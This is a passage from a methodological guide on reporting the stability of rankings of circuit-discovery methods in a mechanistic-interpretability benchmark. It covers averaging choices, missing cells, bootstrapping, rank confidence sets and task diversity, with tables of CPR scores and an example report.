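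The second design is feasible for IOI, where the benchmark's rules produce six distinct kinds of prompt. ARC has only four rules, so a researcher would have to write more, and all of them would have to differ enough to count as separate tests.

For the general claim, twelve tasks with one seed each are better than six tasks with two seeds each, for the same number of runs. If more runs are possible on the same tasks, a second corruption rule is more useful than a second seed. A claim that also covers other models needs at least six models, for the same reason that it needs six tasks.

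The third design takes 24 circuit searches, 12 for each method. Makou and colleagues ran 75 ACDC searches on a single copying task, so the computing time should be manageable. It is harder to write twelve tasks that differ from one another and that the model can do.

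## How to report the stability of a ranking

No comparison described so far has enough tasks to support a general claim about circuit methods, so readers need to know how much a ranking depends on the tasks, models and corruption rules used. A single average doesn't show this. EAP and NAP-IG have similar averages over the benchmark's 11 public CPR scores (0.93 and 0.89), but in Llama, EAP scores 0.56 higher than NAP-IG on ARC Challenge and 0.87 lower on multiple choice.

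### Averaging the same cells in different ways

The benchmark's leaderboard reports two averages for each method, one of its raw cell scores and one of those scores after a sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns a CPR of 0.99 into 0.73 and a CPR of 3.20 into 0.96. Mueller and colleagues apply the sigmoid because the cells have different scales, and a few large scores could otherwise dominate the average.

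The table applies both of them to the public CPR scores. The last column averages within each task first, so the four tasks count equally (with the two parts of ARC treated as one task).

| Method | Average of cells | Average after sigmoid | Average of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.810 | 1.41 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.30 | 0.774 | 1.20 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.712 | 0.87 |
| NAP-IG | 0.89 | 0.693 | 0.82 |
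| NAP | 0.59 | 0.633 | 0.56 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.47 | 0.613 | 0.43 |
| IFR | 0.40 | 0.597 | 0.49 |

The sigmoid doesn't change the order here, but it can when users filter the leaderboard by model. With only the Llama cells, NAP has a higher plain average than EAP with average activations (0.55 to 0.52) but is slightly behind after the sigmoid (0.621 to 0.624). NAP's plain average is high because of a single score of 1.69 on multiple choice, which the sigmoid shrinks.

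The sigmoid also does only part of what Mueller and colleagues want, because it applies the same curve to every cell. The gap between EAP-IG-inputs and random circuits is 3.9 times as large on IOI in Gemma as on arithmetic in Llama, and it is still 2.3 times as large after the sigmoid. The curve fits CMD poorly, since a perfect score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 0.75, typical of random circuits, becomes 0.68.

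Weighting the tasks equally moves IFR ahead of the version of EAP that uses average activations. IFR does best on arithmetic, which has a weight of 1/11 when cells are weighted equally and 1/4 when tasks are. Neither weighting is the correct one, so researchers should report which they used and whether the other gives the same order.

### Missing cells

Averages are not comparable when methods have scores for different cells. Two of the 2025 shared-task entries show how much this matters.

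| Entry | Its own average | EAP-IG-inputs, all 11 cells | EAP-IG-inputs, same cells as the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid ensemble, 3 cells | 1.83 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Edge selection with integer programming, 9 cells | 1.74 | 1.56 | 1.68 |

The edge-selection entry leads EAP-IG-inputs by 0.06 on the nine cells they share. The gap between their overall averages is larger, at 0.18, because the edge-selection entry has no scores for the two ARC cells in Llama, where EAP-IG-inputs gets 1.04 and 0.98, well below its average. The hybrid ensemble's lead over EAP-IG-inputs hardly changes when only shared cells are compared, but only because EAP-IG-inputs happens to average about the same on the ensemble's three cells as on the full set.

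Missing cells can also make a lead look smaller. When each method is averaged over all the cells it has results for, the hybrid leads edge selection by 0.09 or 0.10. On the three cells they have in common, edge selection averages 1.55 and the hybrid leads by 0.29.

The scores being compared also have to come from the same test set. The table uses public test set scores for EAP-IG-inputs and private test set scores for the entries. On the private test set, EAP-IG-inputs averages 1.74 across the hybrid's three cells, so the hybrid leads by 0.09.

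Arad and colleagues point out that a team may have left a cell blank because it lacked memory or access to graphics cards before the deadline, so a blank is not evidence that the method fails there. A researcher can still work out how much the blanks could change the ranking. For example, edge selection would keep its lead over the public scores of EAP-IG-inputs across all 11 cells if it averaged more than 0.76 on its two missing cells. If it did no better than random circuits on those two, its overall average would be 1.47 and it would fall behind.

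### Differences per cell and ranks without one task

The simplest addition to an average is the difference between two methods in each cell. For example, EAP's CPR is higher than NAP-IG's in six cells and lower in five. The average difference, EAP minus NAP-IG, is 0.15 on IOI, 0.16 on arithmetic, −0.34 on multiple choice and 0.22 on ARC. A reader can see from these differences that NAP-IG is the better choice on multiple choice, which the overall averages of 0.93 and 0.89 don't show. Seven methods form 21 pairs, so listing the differences is practical only for the pairs that a ranking claim mentions.

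To test the stability of a whole ranking, a researcher can leave out one task at a time and rank the methods again. The next table shows the results for rankings based on the plain average of the public CPR scores.

| Method | All tasks | Without IOI | Without arithmetic | Without multiple choice | Without ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
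| EAP | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| NAP-IG | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NAP | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| EAP, average activations | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| IFR | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

The first two places don't depend on any single task, but third and fourth place do, and NAP drops from fifth to last when multiple choice is left out. This test is lenient because any two of these columns share at least half of their tasks, so a changed rank is a clear warning. An unchanged rank is only mildly reassuring, both for that reason and because the test can't show how a task unlike the other four would affect the ranking.

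### Resampling tasks before prompts

A bootstrap can measure how stable a ranking is. To compare two methods, the researcher draws as many tasks as the benchmark has, with replacement. Within each drawn task, the researcher draws test prompts with replacement, using the same prompts for both methods, and recomputes the scores and the average difference between the methods. After a few thousand repetitions, the researcher reports the share in which the first method scored higher on average and the range of the middle 95% of differences.

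*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs within each task but keeps every task. In tests on 26 Atari games, it gave good confidence intervals with as few as ten runs per game, but the intervals were too narrow with three. This method shows whether a result would hold if someone repeated the runs on the same tasks, but not whether it would hold on other tasks. Likewise, resampling only the prompts of a circuit benchmark can't show whether a ranking would hold on other tasks.

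With four tasks, there are only 4⁴ = 256 possible task draws, so all of them can be checked without simulation. EAP beats NAP-IG in the 189 draws (74%) that contain multiple choice at most once, and loses in the rest. This percentage leaves out prompt noise, because the published tables don't give scores for single prompts.

However, four tasks are too few for the bootstrap to be trustworthy. EAP-IG-inputs beats EAP on all four task averages, by 1.29 on IOI, 0.44 on arithmetic, 0.17 on multiple choice and 0.28 on ARC. The bootstrap only resamples these four gaps, so EAP-IG-inputs wins in all 256 draws, and the middle 95% of the differences runs from 0.23 to 1.04. A t-test on the same four gaps gives a 95% interval from −0.26 to 1.35. With so few tasks, the t interval represents the uncertainty better, although it assumes that the gaps are normally distributed.

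### Confidence sets for ranks

A confidence set for a rank lists the places a method could plausibly occupy. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, developed a procedure for league tables of neighbourhoods and countries that also works for methods. To find the set for one method, the researcher computes its difference from every other method, with intervals wide enough that all of them are right at once in 95% of samples. If $b$ methods are clearly better (their whole interval is on one side of zero), $w$ are clearly worse and there are $p$ methods in total, the possible ranks are

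$$\{\,b+1,\ \dots,\ p-w\,\}$$

One example ranks five areas of the United States by how well children from poor families do later in life. Trenton has the third-highest estimate. Linton is clearly better than Trenton and Albany is clearly worse, but the intervals for Trenton's differences from Gordon and Jordan include zero, so Trenton could rank anywhere from second to fourth.

When the same procedure is applied to EAP-IG-inputs, with four task averages and a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons, a difference has to be about 6.2 standard errors from zero to count as clear. The largest difference, against EAP with average activations, is 4.9 standard errors. No method is therefore clearly better or worse than EAP-IG-inputs, and its set of possible ranks is 1 to 7. If the 11 cells are treated as independent, the threshold falls to 3.3 standard errors, four methods are clearly worse, and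 the set shrinks to 1 to 3.

The wide set means that four tasks are too few to rule out, at the 95% level, that EAP-IG-inputs is the worst method, not that this is likely. The Bonferroni correction is also conservative. The procedure of Mogstad and colleagues can give narrower sets by allowing for correlations between the differences, but its guarantee is for large samples, and four tasks is a small one. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) addresses this problem. The R package *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) implements the original procedure.

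Bootstrapping the scores, ranking the methods in each sample and reporting the middle 95% of each method's ranks gives unreliable confidence sets. Mogstad and colleagues prove that these intervals can miss the true rank far too often when more than two candidates are tied or nearly tied. Suppose a hundred methods were equally good. Mogstad and colleagues define a rank as one plus the number of strictly better candidates, so every method would have a true rank of 1. Noise would spread the bootstrapped ranks from 1 to 100, and most of the intervals would exclude 1. Near ties are common among circuit methods, many of which are variants of EAP. Bootstrapped ranks can still be plotted to show how uncertain an order is, as Agarwal and colleagues do.

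### Performance profiles

A performance profile shows the whole spread of a method's scores by giving, for every threshold, the share of runs that score above it. A higher curve is better. Agarwal and colleagues recommend profiles because tables of scores become hard to read beyond a few tasks. These are four points on the profiles of four methods, with one public CPR score per cell.

| Method | Above 0.5 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.5 | Above 2.0 |
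|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 11 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 11 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| EAP | 10 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| NAP-IG | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

The profiles of EAP and NAP-IG cross because EAP rarely does very badly, while NAP-IG either does very well or recovers little. The profile of EAP-IG-inputs is at or above EAP's at every threshold.

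A profile doesn't show which cells are high and which are low, so readers can't tell from it that NAP-IG's best scores come from multiple choice. A higher CPR also always counts as better in a profile, even though a CPR far above 1 means that the circuits exaggerate the behaviour. A profile of CMD avoids the second problem.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the runs and averages the rest. This is a good way to keep a few lucky runs from skewing a comparison, but when rankings depend on the task, it can remove the cells that matter. Dropping two cells at each end widens EAP's lead over NAP-IG from 0.04 to 0.13, because it removes NAP-IG's two highest scores, which are on multiple choice in Gemma and Llama.

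### From stable circuits to stable scores

Méloux and colleagues give the most specific advice on stability in circuit research. They recommend repeating every search on at least 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and reporting how much the circuits overlap and how much their error varies. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8. They also recommend testing other settings of the method and varying the intervention, for instance by changing the amount of noise.

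Their threshold is strict by current standards. In their own bootstrap experiment, the average index over all tasks and models was only 0.561.

These recommendations are about the stability of circuits, and the stability of a ranking of methods has to be checked separately. On the copying task, ACDC beat EAP-IG every time at equal size, although ACDC's circuits overlapped little with each other. Two methods could also each find nearly the same circuit in every sample and still swap places, if the gap between their scores is smaller than the effect of the few edges that change. The Jaccard index also gives every edge the same weight, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, while a score depends mostly on the edges with large effects.

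Researchers can apply the same advice to scores with little extra work. They run every method on the same 100 samples of search prompts, score all the circuits on the same held-out prompts, and report, for each pair of methods, the share of samples in which one beats the other. With 100 samples, that share has a standard error of at most five percentage points, which reflects only the variation from drawing different search prompts.

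As with interventions, the researcher can sweep over corruption rules, scoring all the methods under each rule and computing Kendall's tau between the rankings for each pair of rules. The six distinct kinds of corrupted IOI prompt in the benchmark would give 15 values, and the lowest is as informative as the average. The researcher also has to state whether the rule changes in the search, in the test or in both. Changing it only in the search shows which methods still work when the corrupted prompts are unsuitable, while changing it in both shows which method is best for a different question about the model.

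A report should name the pairs of methods that swap places, as well as giving tau. If the top two of seven methods swap and the rest keep their order, tau is still 0.90, but a reader choosing the best method would now pick a different one.

### Diverse tasks make a ranking less stable

These checks create an awkward incentive, because the easiest way to pass them is to choose tasks that resemble one another. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, studied this problem for benchmarks of ordinary machine-learning models by treating each benchmark as an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. They measure diversity by how much the tasks disagree:

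$$W = 1 - \frac{12\,\Sigma}{n^2(m^3-m)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks and $m$ is the number of candidates. Each candidate's ranks are summed over the tasks, and $\Sigma$ is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. $W$ is 0 if all the tasks give the same order and close to 1 if there are many tasks and their orders are random.

For the seven circuit methods and the four task averages, the rank sums are 5, 11, 14, 14, 22, 22 and 24. Their average is 16, so $\Sigma$ is 290 and $W$ is 0.35. Zhang and Hardt report 0.16 for the language benchmark GLUE, whose tasks are fairly similar, and 0.82 for the more varied OpenLLM. With only four tasks, random rankings would give an average $W$ of 0.75, so 0.35 indicates moderate disagreement.

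Their second measure is sensitivity, the largest change in the final ranking that irrelevant changes can cause. For benchmarks that average scores, the irrelevant change replaces some of a task's correct labels with random ones. The models should stay in the same order on that task, but the gaps between them shrink, so the task has less weight in the average. Across seven benchmarks and three reference cases, diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96. All the real benchmarks were close to the line between a benchmark that repeats a single task and one with random scores.

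The same idea applies to circuit methods, where a useful check is how much the task weights would have to change to reverse the order of two methods. NAP-IG overtakes EAP if multiple choice counts 1.6 times as much as each of the other tasks, but it overtakes EAP-IG-inputs only if multiple choice counts 15 times as much. No choice of weights puts EAP-IG-activations ahead of EAP-IG-inputs, because it trails on all four task averages.

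Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids the problem of different scales, but adding a method can then change the order of the others. Zhang and Hardt apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, which implies that no reasonable way of combining ranks can always keep two candidates in the same order when someone adds a third. Among circuit methods, EAP is ahead of NAP-IG when NAP is left out, with an average rank of 3.25 over the four tasks against 3.5. With NAP included, they tie at 3.5, because NAP beats EAP on multiple choice. Adding a second weak node method with the same pattern of results would put NAP-IG ahead, even though its scores and EAP's would stay the same. In more than half of the benchmarks that Zhang and Hardt tested for this effect, adding models could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the ranking.

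Sensitivity measures the worst case, found by searching for the most damaging change, so it overstates how much a ranking would usually move. High diversity can mean that tasks need different methods or that their scores are noisy, since both produce disagreement. The trade-off affects only the combined ranking, so adding a task to the benchmark doesn't make a claim about another task less stable.

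Dropping multiple choice from the benchmark would make its ranking look more stable, but only because this removes the task on which node methods win. It is better to keep the varied tasks and report $W$ next to the ranking. The Python package *BenchBench* (2024) calculates both measures. Even tasks within one benchmark can differ greatly in what they measure. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) tested how well a few tasks, chosen after the full results were known, reproduce a benchmark's full ranking of AI agents. Spearman's rho ranged from 0.99 on one benchmark to 0.75 on another.

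### An example report

The report below covers one ranking claim and uses only published scores. The t interval for the average lead includes zero even though EAP-IG-inputs leads in every public cell. Its lead is much larger on IOI than on the other tasks, and with only four values, this makes the average very uncertain.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | EAP-IG-inputs finds circuits with a higher CPR than EAP |
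| Range tested | four tasks and four models, in 11 cells; both methods have scores for every cell |
| Average gap in CPR | 0.63 over cells, 0.55 over tasks |
| Gap by task | IOI 1.29, arithmetic 0.44, multiple choice 0.17, ARC 0.28 |
| Cells won, public test | 11 of 11 |
| Cells won, private test | 9 of 11; behind on multiple choice in Gemma (−0.43, possibly an error in the table) and Llama (−0.11) |
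| Average gap with one task left out | from 0.30 (without IOI) to 0.67 (without multiple choice) |
| 95% interval for tasks in general | −0.26 to 1.35, from a t-test on four task averages |
| Result on CMD | 4 wins, 4 ties, 3 losses |
| Corruption rules | one per task, so stability across rules is unknown |
| Repeated searches | none published for these scores, so variation between search samples is unknown |
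| Conclusion | The claim holds on the public test for these tasks, models and corruption rules. EAP-IG-inputs is also the better choice for a new task if the aim is a high CPR, but four tasks are too few to establish a general lead, and it has no clear advantage on CMD. |
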